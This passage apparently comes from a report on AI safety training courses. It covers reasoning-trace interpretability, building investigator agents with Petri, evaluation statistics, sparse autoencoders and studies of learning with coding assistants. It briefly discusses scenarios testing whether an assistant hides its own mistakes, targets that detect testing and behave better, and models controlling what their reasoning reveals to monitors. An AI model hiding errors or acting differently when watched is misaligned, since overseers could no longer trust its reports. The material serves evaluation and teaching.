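A reasoning model might make 3,000 such passes before it answers, and each one depends on the tokens chosen in all the earlier ones. In a talk on *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) list what makes this hard to study. The calculation is very long. The model picks tokens partly at random, so a second run may take another route. Tokens are discrete, so researchers can't change a word slightly, as they would a number, or use calculus to trace the answer back through it. It is also unclear how large a piece of the reasoning to study. A hook can help explain why the model wrote "alternatively"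 at one point, but it won't show whether the final answer would have been different without that sentence.

Paul Bogdan, Uzay Macar and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2025, which ARENA's participants replicate. *Thought Anchors* divides the reasoning into sentences, because a sentence often makes a single point and there are 10 to 30 times fewer sentences than tokens. For each sentence, the researchers did the following:

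1. They kept everything before the sentence and had the model write a new one in its place.
2. They let the model continue to a final answer, and repeated this 100 times.
3. They kept the runs in which the new sentence meant something different from the original.
4. They compared the answers with those from runs that kept the original sentence.

Without the third step, many runs would restate the original sentence in other words, and the sentence would look less important than it is.

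The researchers used mathematics problems and an open model, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. One problem asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit takes four binary digits, so the obvious answer is 20. But the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and the leading zero doesn't count, so the right answer is 19. In the response they studied, the model was heading for 20 until it wrote a sentence proposing to convert the number to decimal and count the binary digits from there.

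To see how the measurement works, suppose that 80% of the runs with this sentence end in 19 and the rest in 20, and that only 30% end in 19 when the model writes something else. The sentence then raises accuracy by 50 percentage points. A more general measure compares the whole distribution of answers:

$$\text{importance} = \sum_a q(a) \log \frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$$

where $p(a)$ is the share of runs ending in answer $a$ with the original sentence and $q(a)$ is the share without it. Here this gives $0.3 \log(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 \log(0.7/0.2) \approx 0.58$. The measure also picks up a sentence that changes one wrong answer into another, which accuracy alone would miss. However, it becomes infinite if an answer appears only after the sentence has gone, because $p(a)$ is then zero. Participants need to add a small amount to every count first.

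Most sentences mattered little. Those with an outsized effect, which the researchers called thought anchors, generally stated a plan or addressed doubt, such as a decision to go back and check. The researchers also found attention heads, the model components that bring in information from earlier text, that consistently attended to the anchors from later sentences. In a third test, they blocked attention to a sentence and measured the effect on the sentences after it.

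ARENA participants reproduce the resampling and the work on attention, so they still need what they learned in the earlier interpretability exercises. They finish by applying the analysis to a published case of a model misbehaving in a test scenario.

Resampling takes a lot of compute. Resampling each sentence of a 100-sentence response 100 times requires 10,000 continuations, some of them thousands of tokens long. Bogdan and colleagues released their runs as a dataset, so course participants can resample a few sentences themselves and analyze the published runs for the rest. A course can also keep using the dataset if the model becomes hard to run.

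Participants may underestimate how much chance affects their results. With 100 runs on each side and accuracy near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so chance alone can easily produce gaps of up to 14 points. If only 40 of the replacement runs remain after the third step, that range widens to about 18 points. Someone who tests 100 sentences at the usual 5% level should also expect about five to look important even if none of them are. In a good exercise, participants would rerun the top few sentences with fresh samples before interpreting them.

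The measure also has a flaw that the same group later addressed. When researchers remove a sentence, the model may express the same idea two sentences later and reach the same answer, so the removed sentence seems not to matter. *Thought Branches* (2025), the paper behind the 2026 talk, counts how many times researchers must remove an idea before it stays away, and bases a stricter measure only on runs where it never returns. This better isolates the idea's effect but can leave little data. If an idea comes back in 90 runs out of 100, only ten are left, and they may be unusual in other ways. ARENA's announcement mentions only the original paper and its extension to misbehavior. A short additional exercise could cover the refinement, since participants could apply the new filter to runs they already have.

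Some participants used the method before ARENA had a lesson on it. *Understanding Reasoning with Thought Anchors and Probes*, by JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz, describes a five-day project from the seventh cohort, which ended weeks before the exercises came out. They applied resampling and attention analysis to legal reasoning, and also stopped the model early and trained probes to track its changing judgment. They found thought anchors there too, but these centered on the facts rather than on planning. This suggests that instructors should present the finding about planning sentences as a result about mathematics, though one short project can't establish how models reason about law.

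### From multiple-choice questions to investigator agents

Lessons on evaluation have changed as models have changed. *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture that accompanies Lambert's book, starts with prompts that gave a model a few solved examples and let it continue the pattern. Once developers trained models to follow instructions, testers could ask questions directly. As the questions became more open-ended, testers began using one language model to grade another's answers. The lecture ends with agents working in sandboxes, which are isolated computer environments that limit the damage an agent's mistakes can do.

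ARENA's evaluation week follows a similar path. Participants describe a way a model could cause harm, use a language model to help write multiple-choice questions about it, and run them. Then they build agents and their scaffolding, which is the code that gives a model its tools and passes back the results. They do most of this with Inspect, an open-source library from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

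Moving from questions to agents takes fairly few changes in Inspect. A test has a dataset of tasks, a solver that produces a response and a scorer that grades it. In UK AISI's *Agent Basics*, an agent is a solver that uses tools and calls the model. Participants who have built a multiple-choice test can keep its overall structure, replace the single model call with an agent, and write a new scorer. They can use Inspect's built-in agent, write their own or bring one in from another library. Writing a simple one first is probably worth the hour it takes, since most failures in later exercises happen in the loop of model and tool calls, which a built-in agent hides.

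A participant still has to invent the tasks, and a few dozen hand-written scenarios may miss the behavior. Petri, which Anthropic released and Meridian Labs now maintains, automates the design of scenarios. *A Multi-Agent Extension for Petri* describes how Petri uses three models. An auditor designs a scenario from a plain-language description of what to test, a target responds to it, and a judge scores the result. The auditor also makes up what the target's tools return, though the target may act as if the tools were real.

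ARENA's investigator set begins with a published study in which one model plays a vulnerable user and another responds over several turns. The exercise shows that some bad responses appear only later in a conversation, so a single question would miss them. Participants then build a small version of Petri with Inspect before using the full tool.

As an example, take a test of whether an office assistant admits a mistake that nobody has noticed. A participant would build it in roughly this order:

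1. Write the instruction for the auditor, including what counts as admitting the mistake.
2. Have the auditor set the scene: a spreadsheet task, a tool for editing files and an error that the assistant will discover in its own earlier work.
3. Pass the scene to the target. When it calls a tool, send the call to the auditor, which writes a plausible result.
4. Repeat until the target finishes or reaches a limit on turns.
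5. Give the judge the full transcript and a scoring guide.
6. Read some transcripts by hand, without looking at the judge's scores, and compare.

Several things can go wrong without stopping the code. The auditor may show the target a file and later generate a different version of it. It may also put too much pressure on the target. If it tells the target that the client must never be told about errors, the test measures obedience to an instruction rather than a tendency to hide mistakes. The target may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Petri now has features to address this last problem, and ARENA's participants build a simple version of one.

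What looks like misbehavior may also have an innocent explanation. The assistant might not have noticed the error, or it might have run out of turns before writing its summary. ARENA's set on the science of misalignment teaches participants to look for such explanations by changing one feature of a scenario at a time.

### Baselines and statistical significance

Participants in ARENA's eighth cohort asked for more guidance on baselines and statistical significance, and the office assistant example shows why. Suppose the assistant hides its mistake in 6 of 20 runs. That figure means little without a baseline. If the hypothesis is that the assistant hides mistakes to avoid blame, the natural baseline is the same scenario with no blame attached, where it might hide the mistake in 2 of 20 runs.

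Six against two could be due to chance. If blame made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still appear about 24% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. If the percentages were the same but the counts were 30 of 100 against 10 of 100, that probability would be less than 0.1%. So the participant should run the test more times before explaining the result.

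More runs don't always mean more evidence. A participant might write five scenarios and run each 20 times. If runs of the same scenario tend to agree, the 100 transcripts contain much less information than 100 separate scenarios would. The usual correction is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)c}$$

where $m$ is the number of runs per scenario and $c$ is the correlation between them. With $n = 100$, $m = 20$ and $c = 0.5$, the effective number is about 9.5. Writing more scenarios would help far more than running the same five again.

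The judge makes mistakes too. Imagine that the target really misbehaves in 2% of runs, and that the judge catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It will flag

$$0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.05 = 0.067$$

or 6.7% of all runs, more than three times the true rate, and nearly three quarters of the flagged transcripts will be harmless. Reading only the flagged ones would expose the false alarms but not the cases the judge missed, so participants should also read a random sample of the others.

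People also tend to revise a prompt until it gives an interesting result. If a participant tries ten versions and none has a real effect, the chance that at least one reaches significance at the 5% level is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, about 40%. The participant can avoid this by using one set of scenarios to choose a version and another to report results.

None of this depends on agents, and multiple-choice questions are still a good way to learn it. A model that guesses among four options scores 25% on average, so a score of 30% on 50 questions doesn't show knowledge. If "A" is the right answer 40% of the time, a model that always picks "A" scores 40%. Participants can find these faults in minutes, whereas a single agent run may take an hour. ARENA could adapt material from university courses. Durrett's 2026 lecture *LLM Evaluation* covers significance, repeated testing, human and model grading, and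 contamination, which occurs when test questions have leaked into a model's training data.

Evaluations were the favorite part of the course for only one of the 26 participants, but several who criticized the week said ARENA should keep it. Adding a half-day on the calculations above might improve the week more than adding another tool.

### How long the new lessons will last

Exercises that depend on models writing out their reasoning seem the most likely to become outdated. Future models may solve more problems without visible reasoning, or learn to control what their written reasoning reveals. Participants would then learn less from reading it.

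Either change would weaken the case for the Thought Anchors lesson. In their talk, Macar and colleagues argued that reasoning models can do far more than other models but need their written reasoning to do it. If models come to need it only for the hardest problems, a course will have to keep finding harder problems. The researchers also acknowledged that written reasoning isn't always faithful, so the method never assumed that every sentence was an accurate account of the model's reasoning.

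The effect on each exercise depends on what participants use the reasoning for.

| Exercise | How it uses visible reasoning | A change worth making |
|---|---|---|
| Thought Anchors | Measures the effect of written sentences | First test the model with no written reasoning |
| Science of misalignment | Participants may read it for the model's motives | Confirm any motive by changing the scenario |
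| AI control | A monitor may read it | Compare monitors with and without access to it |
| Investigator agents | The judge may read it | Score the same transcripts with it hidden |
| RLVR | The checker grades only the answer | None |

The Thought Anchors exercises will keep working because the open model they use doesn't change, but the assumption that newer models behave the same way may go out of date. A quick way to check is to have a model answer the problems immediately, without reasoning first. If it solves 30% of them that way and 90% after reasoning, it relies heavily on the written steps. If a newer model solves 85% immediately, resampling will find few important sentences, and participants might wrongly conclude that the model's reasoning has no turning points.

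Dropping these lessons now would be a mistake. Researchers can still learn a lot from written reasoning, as Macar and colleagues point out, and ARENA also teaches probes and activation oracles, which don't depend on written reasoning. An exercise could have participants predict a model's answer from its written reasoning and from a probe, then examine the cases where the two predictions differ.

The reinforcement learning lesson should go out of date more slowly. Researchers keep adjusting GRPO, and Oakland University's demonstration already has switches for four fixes, including the one for uniform groups, but each fix is a small change to an update that participants have written themselves. The lesson on investigator agents falls somewhere in between. The design with an auditor, a target and a judge is likely to last, but Petri has already changed maintainers and gained an extension for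 testing several agents together. If Petri changes again, participants can still use ARENA's small version.

### What participants still wanted

The most frequent requests from ARENA's eighth cohort were for agentic coding workflows (ways of giving programming work to agents and checking it), red teaming, scalable oversight and deeper coverage of AI control. Participants also asked for model organisms, jailbreaks, debate and evaluations inspired by cognitive science. ARENA didn't say how many people asked for each, so with 26 participants, a "frequent" request could have come from four or five.

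Some of these would need little new code. Red teaming is close to what the investigator set teaches, and a maintainer could add a section where participants improve the auditor's strategy and measure whether it finds more. Debate also uses three models, with two arguing and one judging, so participants could adapt the loop they wrote for Petri. Model organisms would take longer because the emergent misalignment set uses models that other researchers have trained. Participants would need the time and computing power to train their own, and a way to check for the intended flaw.

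Agentic coding is a way of working rather than a branch of alignment research, and participants would use it in every other exercise. Lessons on it are also likely to go out of date fastest, since the tools can change between cohorts. A lesson on a particular product's commands might last a few months, but one on how to divide a task, write a test before the agent starts and review the agent's changes should last longer. ARENA could teach that lesson with its existing exercises.

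## Dividing teaching time between foundations and current methods

A lesson on working with coding agents would have to fit into a course that is already full. ARENA's material has grown a lot since 2025, but the course still lasts four or five weeks, so each new exercise set replaces an older one or leaves less time for everything else. The hardest choices are between foundations, such as how a transformer works or why policy gradients improve a model, and the methods researchers are using this year.

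### The case for foundations

Knowledge of foundations stays useful longer than knowledge of particular tools. Someone who learned policy gradients to understand RLHF could reuse almost all of that knowledge when RLVR came along, whereas SAELens went from version 5 to version 6 in two days. A course gets only a few weeks with each participant, so it makes sense to spend them on material that will still be true in five years.

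Foundations also help participants read new papers. Syllabus writers in December can't know which papers will matter next summer, but most of those papers will assume that the reader understands attention, gradients and basic probability. Participants who have written attention by hand, rather than only calling a library function, can follow the attention analysis in *Thought Anchors* fairly quickly because they don't have to learn attention and the new method at the same time.

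The best argument for teaching foundations is probably that they help people notice wrong results. A notebook moved to TransformerLens 3.0 without the right fix can give wrong answers with no error message, and only someone who knows what layer normalization does has reason to suspect them.

Coding agents make foundational knowledge harder to judge from finished work. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students took a quiz on web programming and then built a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code, while others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. Among the agent's users, quiz scores did not predict how well the finished game worked, but they did predict how well the students understood their own code. An instructor who looked only at the games could not have told which of these students knew the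 basics. Web programming is very different from interpretability, but a mentor reading a fellow's results faces much the same problem.

Some employers also want this kind of depth. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes engineers who can make sound decisions about complex systems and turn vague requirements into working software, even in unfamiliar settings. Knowing a particular library helps little with these tasks.

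### The case for current methods

The same hiring managers most wanted people who can "hit the ground running", and ARENA's participants may have to do so almost immediately. Of the 26 people who finished the eighth cohort, six had full-time AI safety jobs starting within four months and another six were in hiring processes. A MATS fellowship lasts 10 to 12 weeks, so a fellow who spends the first three weeks learning the mentor's tools has at most three quarters of the fellowship left.

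Much of what mentors expect is also practical and recent. *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, which shares code used by one mentor's MATS scholars, covers the terminal, package management, AI coding tools such as Cursor, and the difference between a quick sprint to test an idea and a longer project. A fellow would use most of this every day but wouldn't learn it from a linear algebra textbook.

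General understanding may not be enough for technical jobs. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, from the careers organization 80,000 Hours, reports a survey of people who run leading AI safety groups. Several said that a talented applicant could learn enough about AI from a BlueDot course or a fellowship, except for technical research roles. A course for those roles presumably has to teach people to do some of the work.

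Learners can also look up older material when they need it. Years of lectures, textbooks and worked notebooks cover transformers and PPO, and learners can ask a language model to explain either. A recently published method may have only a paper and a demonstration notebook. On this view, teachers should spend their time on topics that have few good explanations.

A course can even start with a current result and let students pick up the foundations along the way. Windows on Theory's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* describes the application homework for a Harvard course in fall 2025. Before the first class, students had to replicate a variant of the emergent misalignment result, with starter code, instructions and up to $40 for computing. This gives students who don't know how fine-tuning works a good reason to learn. But the homework also helped select students for a course with limited places,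 so while it shows that some people can begin this way, it provides little evidence about those who got stuck.

### What fits into fifteen days

There are good arguments for teaching both foundations and current methods, but a course may not have time for both. ARENA has three main taught weeks, or 15 working days. The seven exercise sets at the top of its February 2026 announcement take one to two days each, and the eighth set, on the science of misalignment, brings the total to 8 to 16 days. The new material alone could fill the taught weeks, leaving no time to build a transformer or learn what a reward is.

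Keeping nearly everything in the course left the eighth cohort short of time. Its interpretability week listed eleven topics for five days, from training a transformer to attribution graphs. Some participants said that they and others got only about halfway through the intended material. At that pace, covering all of it would take around ten days, two thirds of all the taught time. ARENA doesn't say how many people fell behind, but around ten of the 26 criticized the morning lectures, most often for being rushed.

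A longer course is not an obvious solution. Twenty participants thought the length was right, and the six who found it too short mostly wanted time to review and catch up rather than more topics.

The split between foundations and current methods also depends on how far participants get before time runs out. The attribution graphs and investigator sets, for example, have participants build their own versions of tools before introducing the ones researchers use. This is a sensible order for teaching, but someone who gets only halfway never reaches the researchers' tools. If the maintainer puts the newest work at the end of every set, slower participants will learn the foundations but not the current methods, even if the syllabus includes both.

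A maintainer can avoid this by budgeting days before choosing topics. For example, ARENA could reserve six of the 15 days for foundations that everyone needs (transformers, hooks, policy gradients, PPO, designing an evaluation and building an agent) and two for catching up. The remaining seven days would fit three to seven of the new sets. Participants wouldn't all have to take the same ones, because McDougall made the sets largely independent. A participant going on to work on evaluations could do investigator agents while others did probes. The teaching assistants would then have to support several sets on the same day, so ARENA might offer two or three at a time rather than all eight.

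### Where teaching saves the most time

ARENA asked its eighth cohort how long they would have needed to reach the same level by studying alone. Their answers roughly indicate where a week of teaching helps most.

| One-week block | Estimated self-study time | Weeks saved |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 2.6 weeks | 1.6 |
| Transformers and interpretability | 2.4 weeks | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.3 weeks | 2.3 |
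| Evaluations | 1.3 weeks | 0.3 |

Participants thought that four weeks of teaching had replaced 9.6 weeks of private study in total. Reinforcement learning saved the most time. If the averages also hold for single days, moving one day from evaluations to reinforcement learning would save about two days of private study for a participant who wanted to learn both subjects.

The figures also weaken the argument that people can look up older material later, since having many explanations available evidently doesn't make a subject quick to learn. Neural networks and reinforcement learning are the oldest subjects in the course and have the most books and lectures, yet participants expected those two to take them the longest. Of the 27 people who started the course, 25 chose to attend the optional fundamentals week.

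But the estimates measure how hard a subject is to learn alone, and a hard subject isn't necessarily a useful one. A taught week of medieval Latin would probably save several weeks of self-study too. One way to allow for usefulness is to multiply the weeks saved by the chance $p$ that a participant will need the subject:

$$\text{expected saving} = p \times (\text{self-study weeks} - 1)$$

If 30% of participants will need reinforcement learning and 90% will need evaluations, the expected savings are $0.3 \times 2.3 = 0.69$ weeks and $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$ weeks. Teaching reinforcement learning still saves more time, and would unless participants were nearly eight times as likely to need evaluations. But this result depends on very uncertain estimates. If participants underestimated the self-study time for evaluations by just half a week, that threshold would fall from almost eight to less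 than three.

Participants were guessing how long it would have taken them to learn the material alone, which they hadn't tried, and it's easy to misjudge this for a subject you already know. The estimate for interpretability was 3.5 weeks in the sixth cohort, 3.2 in the seventh and 2.4 in the eighth. Language models may have made it easier to study alone, or the eighth cohort, which had many doctoral students, may have been more confident. Participants who covered only half the material would also have had less to relearn. Each explanation would call for a different change to the interpretability week.

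The low figure for evaluations is also ambiguous. Participants found those exercises less polished, so they may have thought they could have learned as much alone because the week taught them too little. In that case, ARENA should improve the week before considering whether to shorten it.

The formula also assumes that people who missed a subject would go and learn it. One participant said that the main benefit of ARENA was the structure and motivation to do the work at all, and that speed mattered less. If a week were cut from the course, someone like that would never learn the material, even if they could have learned it on their own in nine days. Self-study estimates help a maintainer choose between two subjects they already think are important, but can't show which subjects are important.

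### Whether sparse autoencoders still deserve their place

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a good test case for deciding what to cut from a curriculum. They were near the center of interpretability research when many of today's exercises were developed, but one of the leading teams has since made them a lower priority.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which are much simpler and need much less compute. Partly as a result, the team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research "for the moment". Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion on several other tasks. Simple baselines achieved similar results to SAEs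 even on jobs where SAEs had looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality data. Kantamneni and colleagues did not rule out other uses.

A short calculation shows one way an SAE can lose. A linear probe learns a direction $w$ from labeled examples and computes $w \cdot x + b$ from the model's internal values $x$. An SAE never sees the labels. It turns $x$ into feature strengths $f_i$, rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from them, and in a common version trains by minimizing

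$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

where the second term keeps most features at zero. For a single feature of true strength $a$, considered on its own, the best value is $f = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a feature of strength 1 shrinks to 0.8 and a feature of strength 0.15 disappears. If the weak feature is the one that signals harmful intent, a probe on the original values can still use it, but a probe on the SAE's features can't. Newer designs reduce the shrinkage, though they also have to leave something out.

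*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published around the start of December 2025, describes the team's move away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and toward problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. It recommends "method minimalism", which means starting with prompting, steering, probes or reading a model's reasoning, and trying something more complex only if those fail. For example, Nanda (2025) reports in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering worked better than more complex methods in Anthropic's research on whether a Claude model recognizes that it is being tested. He called himself "a big convert to probes" in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

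The team didn't abandon SAEs altogether. In late 2025, Smith and Nanda were co-supervising a project that used them, and in 2026 BlueDot Impact published a post about using them to explore the personas that models adopt. The team's statement is a year old, so a maintainer should look for a newer one before making a large cut based on it.

ARENA still teaches SAEs. McDougall kept the exercises when he reorganized the chapter the following February, even though he was one of the DeepMind researchers who reported the negative result. He seems to see their purpose as modest. In an earlier comment about SAEs trained on very small models, he wrote that ARENA includes them "mostly for illustration of key concepts" and that the results aren't especially informative. Attribution graphs also build on the idea of splitting a model's activity into features, so participants who skipped SAEs would find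 the attribution graph exercises harder.

ARENA could reasonably cut the SAE material to about half a day and add a comparison with a probe. Participants would train one probe directly on a model's activations for harmful and harmless prompts, train another on an SAE's features for the same prompts, and test both on prompts from another source. They would learn what an SAE does, practice using a baseline, and see why a leading team changed its mind about SAEs. Longer exercises on training and comparing different SAEs could become optional.

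DeepMind's disappointing results with SAEs don't justify cutting days from interpretability as a whole. The participant who questioned the emphasis on interpretability was raising that broader issue. The DeepMind team still works on interpretability, and the probes it prefers to SAEs for many purposes are an interpretability method that ARENA already teaches.

### ARENA and BlueDot on coding assistants

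Coding assistants could help participants finish more exercises in the limited time available. ARENA used to advise against using these assistants, because writing out details such as the matrix multiplications in attention helps people understand how a model works. In February 2026, McDougall still partly agreed with that advice but had come to lean toward letting more people use the assistants.

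He then had to explain why anyone needs exercises if they can give an agent the paper. His first reason was that ARENA has tested its notebooks, which makes them more reliable. This reason is getting weaker because a good agent can now repair most broken imports, although it might also change an exercise's result in the process. His second reason was that the explanations, functions and tests come in an order that builds on what the participant already knows. The third was that the exercises show how a method fits into the field and why anyone would use it. The last was that some exercises, such as the failed experiment on emergent misalignment, teach skepticism by showing how research goes wrong.

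One experiment gives the second reason some support. *AI Cosmos (2026)* describes a trial in which 54 people studied with an ordinary chatbot, a model prompted to act as a teacher, or the same underlying model inside a structured coding workbench, where they wrote, ran and debugged programs. The workbench group improved most, both among people with lower initial test scores and among those with higher ones. The result is encouraging but not firm, because the researchers were testing their own system on groups of 17 to 19.

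In *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project*, BlueDot Impact tells participants in its 30-hour research sprint to use language models for all of their code. It argues that 30 hours isn't long enough to learn both engineering and research, so participants should practice choosing experiments and learning from surprising results. Faster coding leaves time for more experiments and better writing, which gets people their next opportunity. BlueDot adds that coding with AI is a skill in its own right, and that the most productive researchers already do it.

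This is good advice for a sprint, and BlueDot Impact limits it to that setting, saying there is "a time and a place" for writing everything oneself. According to its *Technical AI Safety Project* page, the sprint is a follow-up to the main course and graduates of that course get priority, so most participants will already have studied the concepts.

Its advice on checking the code is less convincing. It tells participants who worry that the code isn't running the experiment they intended to have the same model summarize it, and to keep asking questions until they feel confident. But a model that misunderstood the experiment may describe the code it meant to write, and the participant's confidence would then rest on the same mistake. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers (2026)* uses a stricter workflow, in which the agent has to keep records and pass validation checks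 before it can mark a result as matched, because the agent's final message "is not enough evidence". A sprint participant could do something similar in ten minutes by running the code on a tiny example with a known answer.

### What experiments show about learning with assistants

The most relevant experiment is in Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who had used Python at least weekly for over a year but didn't know Trio, a library for running several operations at once. This is fairly close to a course in which people who can already program learn an unfamiliar tool.

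In one experiment, engineers had 35 minutes to code two features with the Python library Trio. Half of them had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the correct solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had the assistant averaged 50%, while those who coded by hand averaged 67%, and the gap was largest on debugging questions. The group with the assistant finished coding about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

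The reported effect size was 0.738 standard deviations. One standard deviation was therefore about $17/0.738 \approx 23$ points, and with 26 people in each group the standard error of the difference would be

$$23 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{26} + \frac{1}{26}} \approx 6.4$$

Assistants probably reduced learning here, but the true gap could plausibly be from about 4 to 30 points.

The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted most of the assistant's users by how they had worked. Anthropic's account of the study gives the results for each group.

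| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started alone, then handed over more and more | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
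| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, much the same as the engineers who had no AI. Those who asked only about concepts also finished a few minutes sooner than the engineers without AI, who averaged 25 minutes. An assistant may do no harm if people use it to understand the task, but the participants chose their own approach, and stronger programmers may have asked better questions. The 86% comes from only two people, so it is weak evidence.

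Later experiments found a similar gap between finished work and understanding. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) gave students three short C programming tasks and either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. Among the 55 students analyzed, the ChatGPT group scored 89% on the code and the search group 69%. When they answered questions about the tasks without seeing their code, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the search group 53%. Two days later, the scores were 39% and 52%. Some of the questions were about details of the students' own solutions, which people remember better if they wrote them, so the gap in general programming knowledge may be smaller.

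In the web game experiment, Balepur and colleagues found that the agent's users built a more accurate game in less time, but their understanding of it was more than 0.8 standard deviations lower than the other group's. When they then had to add features with only the limited chatbot, they did slightly better than the other group, apparently because they started from better code. After the researchers adjusted for how well the first version worked, the agent's users did worse.

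How people reviewed the agent's changes also seemed to matter. The seven who accepted edits file by file averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, while the six who let the changes through automatically averaged 62%. Both groups were small, and the file-by-file group had also done better on the first quiz. That group still averaged less than the students who had written their own code.

Other research is less discouraging. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, combined ten studies of programming students with 1,069 participants. Overall, AI made no significant difference to exam results. Students who could use AI in the exam scored 0.76 standard deviations higher than students without it. When they couldn't use it, the difference was −0.06 (range −0.36 to 0.24), so students who had learned with AI did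 about as well on their own as those who had learned without it. The meta-analysis covers work up to December 2025, mostly in school and university courses that lasted for weeks. A teacher may notice during such a course that someone isn't learning, whereas a 35-minute experiment leaves no time to correct bad habits.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI did better on a test without it, by 0.28 standard deviations immediately and 0.21 a week later. Most of those who used it had it explain things, and their gains lasted. The gains faded for the 9% who had it do the writing, though that was probably fewer than ten people.

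The difference between essays and code may explain much of the disagreement. The students with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching. The test covered the topic rather than essay writing, so AI had taken over work that the lesson wasn't meant to teach. Many ARENA exercises are meant to give students practice writing functions, and an assistant that writes the function takes that practice away.

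The type of help people request from AI also seems to affect learning across subjects. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation (2026)* describes a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which AI assistance lowered later unassisted performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was mostly to people who asked for solutions rather than hints. *Faster Completion, Less Learning (2026)* describes a trial with about 1,000 high school students in which free access to GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%.

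None of these experiments tested anything like ARENA, where motivated adults work in pairs for weeks with teaching assistants nearby. Most also used models well behind today's best. Better assistants could explain things more clearly, but they also make fewer mistakes, which may not help people learn. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the engineers who coded by hand ran into more errors, and the researchers suspect they learned to debug by fixing them.

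### What to write by hand

These results fit the rule that participants should write the first version of any code that implements the idea they came to learn, and can leave the rest to an assistant. They can ask for explanations at any time, but not for the code they should write themselves. Exercise authors already list the learning objectives for each section, so they can mark which functions implement one.

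| Exercise | Write by hand | Leave to an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Building a transformer | Attention and layer normalization | Loading weights and text |
| Name completion | The calculation that divides a score among parts of the model | Graphs |
| SAEs | The training objective and the probe for comparison | Pages for browsing features |
| RLVR | The advantage, PPO's limit and the answer checker | Logging and batching |
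| Thought Anchors | The comparison between two sets of answers | Sending requests and saving responses |
| Investigator agents | The loop between auditor, target and judge | Retries and a transcript viewer |

Participants need to implement each idea themselves only once. Someone who has written an attention mechanism in the first week gains little by writing it again in the third, so a coding assistant can write it while they work on something new.

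Before moving on, participants could close the assistant, predict the function's output on a small example, and find a planted bug. This takes about ten minutes and tests debugging, the skill that suffered most in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. For PPO, the bug could be a missing minimum, because the function still gives the right answer as long as the ratio of new to old probability stays within the clipping range. Anyone who can't find the bug should rewrite the function. To save time, experienced participants could take the same test first and skip the exercise if they pass.

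For a research project, participants should leave more of the work to the assistant, as BlueDot recommends. They should still write or check by hand the few lines that calculate the main result, because a mistake there would invalidate everything else. They should also turn off automatic acceptance of edits and read any changes to those lines.

It is hard to predict how much time an AI assistant would free. Suppose a ten-hour exercise set spends four hours on the central ideas and six on everything else. If an assistant cuts the six hours to two, the whole set takes six hours and fits into a day. But in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the assistant reduced the average time by only about 8%. At that rate, the six hours would become about five and a half, and the set would still take more than a day. The savings should be larger on routine code than on an unfamiliar library. ARENA could time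 a few pairs on one set before it promises to cover more material. If the savings are small, the maintainer will still have to choose which sets to drop.

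## Learning through research projects instead of a fixed syllabus

MATS avoids most of these choices because its fellows learn current methods by using them in a research project. Between 2023 and 2026, its shared syllabus shrank from a reading course for everyone to a program of workshops and seminars, mainly because fellows and mentors kept prioritizing other work.

### What MATS used to teach everyone

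In June 2023, 69 people joined a remote training phase before that summer's research began. The shared part was Alignment 201, a reading course from AI Safety Fundamentals, with four discussion sessions. MATS reported that about a quarter of the group attended no sessions and only about 15% attended all four. Many mentors had set reading lists on their own subjects, and some had told their fellows to put the shared course second. The shared course got an average rating of 6.8 out of 10 and a net promoter score (the share of ratings of 9 or 10 minus the share of 6 or lower) of −18. One person wanted more advanced discussions and another wanted a slower pace, a conflict that is hard to avoid when people working on a dozen research agendas take the same course.

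MATS dropped Alignment 201 before the next cohort and replaced it with seven weekly strategy discussions on questions such as how hard alignment will be and which governance measures would reduce risk. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues explained in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that Alignment 201's designers had to allow for remote study, limited facilitation and people with very different backgrounds and plans. Most MATS fellows worked full-time in one place, so MATS could write something closer to their needs.

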